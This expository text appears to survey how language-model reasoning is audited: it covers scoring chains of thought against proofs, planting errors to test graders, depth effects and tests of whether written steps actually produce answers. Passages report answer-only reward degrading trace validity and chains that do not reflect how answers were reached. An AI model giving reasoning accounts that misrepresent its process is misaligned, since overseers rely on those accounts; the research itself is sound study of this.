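Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit steps or errors that appear in the full chain of thought. An auditor can test whether the summary is a valid proof, but should report the result as a score for the summary.

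### Reporting parse failures separately

If a scorer can't parse a chain of thought, counting the chain as wrong mixes parsing failures with reasoning errors. Leaving it out can bias the score, because the reasoning in unparsed chains may be better or worse than in the rest.

An auditor can avoid both mistakes by reporting three numbers. Suppose that out of 100 chains, 70 pass, 10 contain a step that the scorer parsed and rejected, and 20 contain sentences that it couldn't parse and that could affect the result. The proof accuracy is then between 70% and 90%, depending on how many of those 20 are valid. Among the other 80, it is 87.5%. Reading a random sample of the 20 by hand would narrow the range.

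For Zheng and colleagues' results on FOLIO, the range would be almost 32 points wide. They exclude the unanalyzed chains when they compare models, so their FOLIO comparison covers only about two thirds of the data, probably the problems with simpler language.

ProofGrid runs two checkers on the same proofs. The strict one applies the formal language's rules exactly. The tolerant one repairs missing brackets and semicolons, treats "not not A" as "A", and allows some small mistakes in applying rules, but still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow. On a set of 400 fairly easy proof-writing problems, switching to the tolerant checker raised models' scores by an average of 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 60% to 94%. One of its rejected proofs had a sound plan but grouped "A and B and C" as "(A and B) and C" instead of the language's "A and (B and C)". GPT-4o rose only from 10%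 to 15%, because most of its proofs had deeper faults.

The tolerant score accepts some logical mistakes, such as a step that calls C the left half of "A and C", which misstates what an inference rule does. It can still fail a proof for a minor reason, such as an argument by cases in which one case ends in a contradiction instead of the stated conclusion. The paper therefore reports both scores, along with the first error that the tolerant checker could not repair. The error categories distinguish text that doesn't parse, steps that use a statement that hasn't been established, and proofs that reach the wrong conclusion.

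### Planting errors to test the scorer

A scoring program can also have faults. The direct way to find them is to run it on chains of thought whose errors are already known.

Changing one sentence of a correct chain is not quite enough. If the later sentences still rely on the original version, the chain contains several mismatches, and a scorer could notice one of those instead of the planted error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, solve this by recomputing the rest of the chain:

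1. Generate a correct chain in formal notation and verify it with a prover.
2. Pick a step and an error that suits its rule, such as reading "exactly one of A and B" as "both or neither".
3. Replace the step's conclusion with the faulty one, and work out all later steps as if it were true.
4. Check that the faulty conclusion does not follow from what came before. If it does, discard the chain.
5. Translate the correct and faulty chains into English with the same names and background story.

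This produces two chains that match up to a known point, after which the faulty chain stays consistent with its mistake. Chi and Wang use 11 kinds of error, mainly to train models that grade reasoning steps.

They also tested five general-purpose models as graders on 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 94.1% of the steps as valid or invalid, but identified the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. The difference was larger for GPT-5 (86.6% and 57.5%) and GPT-4o (47.9% and 16.0%). A grader can therefore classify most steps correctly and still often misidentify the first error.

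Some planted errors count as errors only under a particular criterion. One of Chi and Wang's stories is about a baker called Monkey Buns. In the correct chain, step 4 establishes that he makes animal-shaped pastries, and step 5 uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain leaves out step 4 but still concludes that baking brings him joy. Its later conclusions all match those of the correct chain, and it reaches the right answer.

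The missing fact follows from the premises, so PrOntoQA's "skip" criterion would count the omission as a skipped step and accept the chain. MATP would label the sentence about joy true. Only a scorer that checks each step against its stated support would flag the omission. Chi and Wang can't use the stage 4 test for errors like this one, so they check the order of the steps instead. About a fifth of their 20,000 training examples have structural errors, including repeating a step that was valid the first time. Anyone using such chains to test a scorer has to decide first which ones it should reject.

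Zheng and colleagues tested MATP on 200 gold chains from PrOntoQA-OOD. They left 50 unchanged, inserted a false sentence in each of 50, removed key steps from another 50 and added irrelevant text to them, and made all of these changes to the last 50. MATP sorted 198 of the 200 into the right group, while GPT-4o sorted 81% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%. These chains were in template English, which MATP translates almost perfectly, so the test is little evidence of its reliability on FOLIO or on a model's own prose. The result is also hard to reconcile with the printed procedure, which would accept a chain with missing steps as long as it stated the conclusion. Either the removed steps included the conclusion, or the program differs from its description.

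A test of a scorer also needs plenty of correct chains, since a scorer that rejected everything would catch every planted error. One of ProofGrid's tasks has 300 proofs, half of them correct, and the model must give the location and type of the first error in the others. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of them. GPT-4o was right about whether a proof was correct 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, and its score fell to 23% when it also had to identify the error.

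Only 38 of these proofs came from a theorem prover, with random errors added to some. Four language models wrote the other 262, whose errors were not planted. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes them because planted errors cover only the mistakes a designer thought of. The model-written proofs take more work to use, since some break a rule of the proof language in unexpected ways although their reasoning is arguably right, and someone has to decide the correct verdict. An auditor could test a scorer for English chains with the same mixture, adding correct proofs that take a different route from the gold one to see how many of them the scorer wrongly rejects.

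## How language models have scored on answers and on steps

On problems with stored proofs, models have usually scored higher on answers than on proofs. The size of the gap depends on the scoring criterion, the depth of the problems and the model's training.

### Early results, 2020 to 2022

Tafjord and colleagues compared their ProofWriter model with PRover on RuleTaker questions, after both had trained on questions of the same depths. A proof counted as correct only if it matched a stored one exactly, apart from the intermediate conclusions, which PRover does not write.

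| Inferences needed | PRover, answers | ProofWriter, answers | PRover, proofs | ProofWriter, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 86.4% |

Answer accuracy alone does not reveal the effect of depth or the difference between the two models. PRover gave the right answer with a wrong proof on at least 34% of the deepest questions. Proof accuracy falls with depth partly because every step has to be right. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each step right would get about 86% of five-step proofs right.

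The gap was much larger on problems deeper than those in the training data. Tafjord and colleagues trained the all-at-once version of their model, which has 11 billion parameters, on questions that needed at most three inferences. They compared it with the version that derives one conclusion at a time while a program adds each to the premises. These are the closed-world results:

| Inferences needed | All at once, answers | All at once, proofs | One at a time, answers | One at a time, proofs |
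|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 27.4% | 98.9% | 87.8% |

Under the open-world assumption, the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of the five-inference questions correctly but gave correct proofs for only 35.1%. The negation cue may explain part of this difference, because a model that can identify a statement as decidable can usually guess its label. When Tafjord and colleagues asked the model about each step of its proofs as a separate question, it confirmed every step for fewer than half of its correct five-inference proofs.

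InstructGPT, by contrast, saw only eight solved examples per question and had no special training on PrOntoQA. Saparov and He tested it and other versions of GPT-3 in 48 experiments of 400 questions each, and only InstructGPT did better than chance. The experiments varied the model, the number of hops, the order of the premises and the vocabulary.

Most of the model's steps were sound. In five-hop problems with invented concepts, 93.2% of the steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) That rate is too low for reliable proofs, because a five-hop chain has eleven sentences. If each had a 93.2% chance of being sound, fewer than half of the chains would have no faulty sentence.

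In InstructGPT's failed proofs, the first mistake was usually a misleading step, a valid inference that leads away from the gold proof. Smaller models were more likely to first go wrong with an invalid step or one that skipped something. InstructGPT sometimes returned to the gold proof, but the longer it had been away, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He concluded that InstructGPT could make deductions but had trouble planning a proof.

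They tried two remedies on five-hop problems with the premises in top-down order, where InstructGPT's proof accuracy was 54.5%:

- **Self-consistency.** They sampled 40 chains per question and chose the logical sequence with the highest total probability. Accuracy was 56%.
- **Search examples.** They replaced the solved examples with ones that took wrong turns and then recovered. Accuracy was 55%.

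Each test had only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about ten points either way and the tests could have missed a modest benefit. One example suggests why more sampling would not help. The question was whether Polly, an impus, is angry, and the proof should have stopped at the rule that yumpuses are angry. InstructGPT gave the tokens of the correct chain an average probability of about 95%, but it gave 98% to those of a chain that continued past this rule and then added a made-up rule that rompuses are not angry.

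Across the 48 experiments, answer accuracy closely followed the most permissive proof criterion, which accepts even a bare conclusion, but followed the strict criterion poorly. Saparov and He took this as evidence that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning. The result supports using answers to compare average performance between models or conditions, at least when the questions contain no strong cue. It is not enough to infer from one correct answer that the chain behind it is sound, because two averages can agree even if they count different problems as successes.

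The ProofWriter results show that even average scores for answers and for proofs can differ. That model had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same generator, and its proofs had to match a stored proof exactly. Either of these differences from PrOntoQA could produce a larger gap between the two scores.

### Current models on five-step problems

The strongest models now solve nearly all of these problems. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested models on 600 ProofWriter problems of depth 5 and 500 five-hop PrOntoQA problems. Leading commercial models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored close to the maximum when they reasoned in words. Having them translate the problem into logic for a solver typically added less than one percentage point of accuracy.

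Small models still make mistakes at this depth. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two lightweight models on problems labelled "proved" or "disproved", where guessing would score 50%.

| Model and method | FLD | ProofWriter, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, answer only | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, chain of thought | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answer only | 74.8% | 62.4% |
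| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 87.5% | 61.0% |

Writing out its reasoning helped Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on FLD but not on ProofWriter. On ProofWriter, its F1 score, with the two labels weighted equally, was only 0.55, so it probably favored one of them.

Ling and colleagues focus on correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. A chain of reasoning can contain a false step, omit a necessary one or include steps that contribute nothing. They tested whether four models found these three kinds of error more reliably in chains written by others when given the correct answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the benefit in the twelfth was negligible. An auditor who uses a language model to check steps therefore can't expect much improvement from giving it the correct answer.

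The proposed remedy, CRAFT, samples five chains, keeps the steps that recur and has the model write a new chain from them. It raised GPT-5.4-nano's ProofWriter score from 84.6% to 96.2%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 61.0% to 86.6%. Agreement between chains doesn't explain GPT-5.4-nano's gain, because in a separate comparison the model scored 97.8% when CRAFT started from one chain and 97.2% when it started from five. CRAFT also includes an extra processing pass for ProofWriter, which may have contributed.

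Ling and colleagues found that the rewritten chains scored better on ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures of reasoning quality. These cover how closely the steps match the problem text, whether any step contradicts it and how fluent the writing is. A chain can score well on all of them and still have a gap in its proof, so the better scores don't show that the proofs were more accurate.

### Longer deductions

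Problems with more steps show much larger differences between current models than problems with fewer steps. Juran and colleagues generated 600 problems about individuals and their properties, with up to 20 mandatory steps. They scored only the answers, which could be "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" (cannot be determined). The table covers the 407 problems in which the premises prove or refute the statement.

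| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the "effort" setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, helped gpt-oss-120b only slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score shows that the problems are solvable as written, so gpt-oss-120b's failures come from the model rather than faulty questions.

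On the longest problems, gpt-oss-120b scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, because it almost always answered "neutral" when it was wrong. It typically reported that a premise was missing. Juran and colleagues traced some of these errors by hand and found the premise in the text every time.

The same habit gave the models scores of 97% to 99% on problems whose correct answer is "neutral". Averaged over all 600 problems, gpt-oss-120b at low effort would score about 46%, which would hide both its near-perfect record on undecidable statements and its sharp drop in accuracy on long proofs. Scores on such tests should therefore be broken down by label as well as by depth.

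Longer proofs also tend to come with more premises, so the decline could be due to longer text. When Juran and colleagues looked only at problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss-120b's score still fell from 58% on proofs of up to seven steps to 17% on proofs of 13 or more.

Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy declines with depth. They extended ProverQA's method to problems with 14 to 17 inferences, where models reasoning in words retained 62.2% of their accuracy and models that translated the problem for a solver retained 76.7%. A solver can easily handle 17 inferences, so the models that used one probably lost accuracy by mistranslating longer problems. Misunderstanding the sentences may also account for some of the loss in models reasoning in words.

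The way Wang and colleagues selected these problems may make the scores too high. To remove bad translations, they discarded any problem on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's. This also removes sound problems that were too hard for the model.

### Whether reasoning collapses suddenly

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, argue that performance holds steady as problems become more complex and then drops abruptly, much as water suddenly freezes. They measure complexity with this formula:

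complexity = √(weighted number of logical words + 2 × number of inferences)

"And" and "or" have a weight of 1; "not", "all" and "some" have 2; "if … then" has 3; and the exclusive "either … or" has 3.5. The dataset is sorted into nine levels of complexity, and guessing would score 33%. Here are some of the scores.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
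| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 74.9% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0% | 87.4% | 70.1% | 59.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3% | 87.3% | 71.8% | 48.1% | 46.9% |

The scores clearly fall, but not always suddenly. Qwen3-14B lost 25 points between levels 6 and 7, which fits the comparison with freezing. GPT-4.1 Mini never lost more than 13 points from one level to the next, and its decline looks fairly steady. These models are older, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a perfect record on Juran and colleagues' problems, so these levels may not be general limits.

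If the formula counts every premise, it mixes the difficulty of the proof with the amount of irrelevant material. The two-hop problem about Fae the cat then scores 6.4, but it would score 4 with only the two rules that the proof needs. The formula also predicts accuracy little better than a simple count of inferences. The correlation with accuracy was −0.37 for the number of inferences alone and −0.39 for the full weighted count before taking the square root. Complexity still mattered among problems with similar numbers of premises. In one such group, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 49.6% as the score rose.

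### Blocksworld plans and their length

Frontier models now solve planning problems far larger than PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, with valid plans of up to 1,194 steps in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether such plans are also as short as possible.

They gave Gemini 3 Pro the PDDL rules, one solved example and a new problem, and checked its plans with VAL. In the standard problems, the model has to dig certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them. The length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

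shortest plan = 2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

It takes two actions to move each obstructing block to the table and two to put each goal block except the lowest in place. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked above block 3 and three above block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. An auditor can use this formula to calculate the minimum length even when a planner would take too long to find it.

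Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Bohnet and colleagues report that about 58% of its plans for the standard stacking problems were valid, and that it found a shortest plan for 21% of the problems. If both figures cover the same problems, nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. That would contradict their statement that the model always found the shortest plan when it succeeded on these problems, though the extra actions may have been too few to show up on a graph of long plans.

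A harder version put two goal blocks in each tower, so the model could no longer treat each tower separately. The share of valid plans stayed at about 58%, but the model found an optimal plan for only 10% of problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

Bohnet and colleagues also ran two conventional planners. LAMA, which doesn't have to find the shortest plan, failed or produced increasingly long plans once problems had about 25 goal blocks. An A* search, which guarantees the shortest plan, finished none of the problems within a minute. This comparison makes the standard problems look harder than they are, because a short program that clears each goal block and then builds the tower would solve all of them optimally. General planners don't have this method built in, while Gemini 3 Pro seems to have either derived it or reproduced it from training.

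When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, while its failures often came after very long chains of reasoning. A limit on reasoning length may therefore have stopped it on the largest problems. These results cover only Gemini 3 Pro, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, so newer models may fail at larger sizes or may not fail on these problems at all.

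### What is left to measure at the ceiling

When a model answers every problem of a certain size correctly, an auditor can generate larger ones, which works as long as size is still what makes the problems difficult. A 60-step proof also takes up more of the prompt and gives the model more names to keep apart, so the auditor needs short proofs among many irrelevant premises for comparison.

Testing more problems of the same size can also be informative, because a perfect score doesn't mean a zero error rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on 166 problems with 13 or more mandatory steps. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate on such problems could still be as high as 1.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 problems without a mistake, a modest number for a generator to produce.

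Written steps can also contain errors when the final answer is correct, and scoring only the answer misses them. In the audit for *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, chains with correct answers averaged about 50 steps, of which nearly three were unsupported, though some chains may have had many unsupported steps and others none.

Some tests, such as LogicGraph, also ask for more than one correct solution, so a model that finds at least one proof for nearly every problem can still improve its score. Similarly, planning tests can count unnecessary actions, so a model that already finds valid plans can improve by making them shorter. These scores measure how thorough or efficient a model is rather than whether its solutions are valid.

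### Training on the generator

A model can do well on new problems because it has trained on thousands of similar ones. Tafjord and colleagues' all-at-once model proved 89.3% of closed-world questions at depth 5 after training on questions up to that depth, but only 27.4% after training on questions up to depth 3. The test problems were new to the model in both cases. An auditor who saw only the higher score could easily mistake the effect of training for a general ability to build proofs.

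The same thing happened when the task was to list everything that follows from a set of premises. A model trained on the shallower sets to produce the whole list at once gave the exact list for 92.5% of new theories of the same kind, but for only 44.6% of theories from the deepest set. The version that derived one conclusion at a time scored 93.9% on the deepest set. Training on shallow problems can therefore teach single steps that work at greater depth, provided that something organizes them. Here an outside program organized them, so the result doesn't show that the model could complete a long proof alone.

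Training can also teach a model which answers are common. Juran and colleagues trained small models on existing datasets and tested them on ModalBench, a set of problems about necessity and possibility. The models answered "neutral" to most of its statements, though none were neutral. Another model, trained only on long proofs, answered "neutral" to half of the decidable FLD×2 problems. When it gave a different answer, it was as accurate as models trained on other mixtures. On a test from the same generator as the training data, such habits can match the true answer frequencies and raise the score.

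A little training on a generator's problems doesn't always raise a model's score on them. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one pass of light fine-tuning on single datasets, then tested it with chain-of-thought prompts. Training on PrOntoQA raised its PrOntoQA score only from 67.6% to 69.4%, while training on the human-written FOLIO problems raised it to 71.4%. Training on ProofWriter slightly lowered its ProofWriter score, from 55.2% to 54.0%. In a side experiment with models that only classify text, Juran and colleagues found that training on their own generated problems led to scores one or two points higher on FLD×2's test than training on FLD×2's own data. A high score is therefore less trustworthy when a model has seen problems from the same generator, but it isn't necessarily inflated.

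The choice of training problems can affect the steps as well as the answers. Juran and colleagues trained some models to write proofs. They used either problems in which every planned step was required or ordinary generated problems in the same format. On deep problems, the models trained on problems with only required steps were several times more likely to give the right answer and cite premises sufficient to prove it.

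An auditor usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so has to look for signs of specialization in the scores. One way is to test the model on problems from a second sampler for the same logic, as in the test that exposed the BERT models' shortcuts. Another is to test it on proofs much deeper than those in public datasets. If accuracy drops sharply just past a published maximum, such as ProofWriter's five inferences, training on that dataset is a likely explanation. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because longer proofs give any model more chances to make a mistake.

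## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model can write a valid proof and still have reached its answer some other way. In Fae's problem, it might match "not herbivorous" in the query with the same words in the context, settle on "True", and then write five correct sentences. A model can also write an invalid step and base its answer on it. Comparing the chain with the gold proof shows only whether the chain is valid. To find out whether the answer depended on the chain, researchers have to change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

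The answer can depend on the written steps because a language model writes one token at a time, and the input for each token includes everything written so far. A step such as "Fae is a carnivore" can therefore influence the answer that follows it. But the input also includes the premises and the query, so the model may be able to work out the answer directly from them.

### Models trained on search records

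In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on text that a program can check completely. Each problem is a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and the answer is a path from a start cell to a goal cell. Before giving the path, the model writes a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. Each cell has two numbers: *g*, the number of moves from the start, and *h*, an estimate of the moves that remain. Here *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the smallest *g* + *h* and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list, until it closes the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), a record could begin like this:

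```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
```

Each line gives an operation, a cell, and the cell's *g* and *h*. The checker carries out the operations on its own two lists and reports the first error it finds:

- The text does not parse as an operation.
- The operation refers to a wall.
- The new cell is not next to the cell that the search last closed.
- The search closes a cell that is already closed.
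- The search closes a cell that is not on the open list.
- The record ends before the search reaches the goal.
- The model's final path differs from the path that the record leads to.

Valmeekam and colleagues used a modified version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They trained one model on 500,000 loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. The test sets had 1,000 mazes each.

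| Trained on | Tested on | Correct paths | Valid records among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes | Wilson mazes | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Wilson mazes | mazes with long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Random walls | random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Wilson mazes | 40.8% | 89.0% |

On familiar mazes, then, the Wilson model nearly always wrote a valid record when it found a correct path. In a separate experiment, correct paths had valid records less often on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* records had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, and 87.9% of the correct paths had valid records. It solved only 16.2% of mazes whose A* records had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct paths had valid records. The 51.8% figure is based on about 81 correct paths, so it is uncertain by about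 11 points either way.

A single mistake also makes a record invalid. At five tokens per operation, a record of 4,250 tokens has 850 operations. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 99.92% of its operations right would produce a valid record of that length only about half the time. An invalid record may therefore still describe most of the search correctly.

The checker's last error occurred in 8% of the Wilson model's responses across all the test sets. In these responses, the record was a legal search that reached the goal, but the model then wrote a different path. At least in these cases, the answer did not simply follow from the record.

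### Records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues next shuffled the A* records in the training data, so each maze kept its correct path but had the record of an unrelated maze. They compared models trained on the shuffled records with models trained on correct records and, for Wilson mazes, with a model trained on paths alone.

| Trained on | Tested on | Path only | Correct record | Swapped record |
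|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes | Wilson mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson mazes | caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | caves with loops | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record. On Wilson mazes, their lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance. On random walls, their lead of 33 points is too large for that, and when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with different initial weights, the model trained on swapped records still scored higher, 86.8% to 64.9%.

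They suggest that consistency in the records matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and lower when the training data mixed the two.

The swapped models show that a record can improve accuracy without describing the maze. A model trained on correct records may still use them, since it could learn to read a path off its record, which the swapped model could not. Testing whether it does would require altering its records just before it answers.

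The benefit of swapped records also disappeared in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the records in structured English. All three versions solved at least 98% of new Wilson mazes. On mazes with long corridors, the model trained on paths alone solved 78.2%, the swapped version 76.6% and the version with correct records 99.3%. On the caves, training on paths alone did best. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the swapped version did far better than the model before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone did as well as or better than the swapped version on nearly every kind of maze, so the swapped records contributed little or nothing.

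### Rewarding only the final path

Many large models go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and ignores the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way. One model had already been trained on mazes with random walls and correct records. On mazes of that type, its share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

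Newly solved mazes don't fully explain the fall. Multiplying the two figures shows that the share of all mazes for which the model gave a correct path with a valid record also fell, from about 46% before the training to 39% after it. After the training, the model also much more often closed cells that were not on the open list.

The Wilson model did not follow this pattern. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while the validity of its records stayed at 97% to 98%. So rewarding answers doesn't always make the steps less valid. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* audited another model trained on answer rewards alone and found that nearly 95% of its steps were entailed, though it counted single steps rather than whole chains.

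### The same test on arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly from the same laboratory, used generated word problems. In one problem, for example, each manatee might have 18 of one organ, the number of manatees in each salt marsh might be three more than that, and the model would have to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones.

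| Chains in the training data | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so on long problems, chains from another problem were no more useful than no chain, unlike in the mazes. A chain had to concern the right problem, but not all of it had to be readable to a person. The model trained on lightly scrambled chains began each of its own chains with a jumble of names and numbers. None of these chains passed the checker, yet the model scored as well as the one trained on correct chains.

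Even when the training chains were correct, the share of correct answers with an invalid chain rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of those invalid chains had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could notice only by comparing the chain with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid chain doesn't prove that the model did no useful computation, and that their experiments don't measure whether the answer depended on the chain.

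### The dispute over what the text means

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from the maze experiments and similar work that the text before an answer need not mean anything to a reader. Any meaning it does have, they argue, may come from imitating human solutions in the training data. They accept that the text improves accuracy, and they exclude tool calls, which have to make sense to another program. They want people to base their trust on an independent check of the answer, partly because in one experiment, showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

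They also object to treating a chain's length as a measure of effort. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between the length of the Wilson model's records and maze difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. On 100 trivial problems with the start and goal in open space, the model found only five paths and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

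Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the opposing view of Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. He said that a model that had solved a well-known mathematical problem "is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to its published chain of thought, but OpenAI had published a rewritten summary. Bubeck also dismissed critical experiments by Apple, saying they reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. That may be true of Apple's results, but it doesn't address the maze experiments, which used models trained for the purpose. The maze experiments provide little evidence about large models that write in ordinary language. Changing the chains of thought of such models is a more direct test.

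### Changing the chains of trained models

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models answer questions from several paragraphs of text. They took reasoning chains the models had written, replaced the correct answer in each with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, and asked for a final answer. The chains clearly affected the answers. Four Qwen3 models gave wrong answers to 40% to 64% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, although the right information was still in the prompt.

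However, most of the effect came from the end of the chain. For two of the models, keeping only the last line preserved accuracy to within two points. The answer depended on the conclusion, but this doesn't show that the conclusion depended on the steps before it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that altering only the chain changed a navigation model's decisions, even when the altered chain stayed plausible and differed only in the direction it gave as its conclusion. The model could have copied that direction without using the earlier steps.

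Deleting the whole chain is less informative than changing it. Li and colleagues altered a fact in the paragraphs, such as the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and had the model write a chain from the altered version. They then restored the original paragraphs and asked for the answer. gpt-oss-20b followed the restored paragraphs 24% of the time when it continued directly from its chain, and 78% of the time when it received the same chain and paragraphs in a new request. Deleting the chain lowered accuracy by 4.7 points either way, so deletion alone would not have shown the difference.

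Models can also repair a changed chain of thought if they are allowed to continue it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct chains at five points, made one of seven kinds of change, and let the model continue. The changes included a wrong step, an invented fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The nine open models tested usually still reached the right answer, including on 326 logic problems. They often responded to the change with remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

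An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model ignored the altered step or that it noticed and corrected it. The Qwen3 results probably differ because those models had to answer straight after the edit, with no room to continue reasoning. Li and colleagues likewise found that models corrected most conflicts when they could reason again, though telling them to verify the chain did not have this effect.

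In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing a chain of reasoning reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The paraphrases kept the content but removed most expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Rewriting a step may therefore change the answer by changing the step's tone.

Other tests measure the effect of single steps. Quanta reports that Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open models had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes measuring such effects by slightly altering the numbers in a step and making the model answer immediately. A small effect doesn't prove that the step contributed nothing to the answer, because the chain may state the same fact twice and the test may alter only one mention.

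*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether one step depends on another by deleting the earlier sentence, having the model regenerate the later one with no randomness, and checking whether its meaning has changed. In Fae's problem, an auditor could delete "Fae is a carnivore" and see whether the model still writes "Fae is not herbivorous". If it does, the model may have worked out the missing fact again from the premises without writing it down.

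### A model that has to use its steps

The iterative version of ProofWriter is built so that the answer depends on the steps. The model receives the facts and rules but not the question. It writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with its one-step proof. A program adds the conclusion to the facts and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes "None". The program then looks for the question or its negation among the conclusions.

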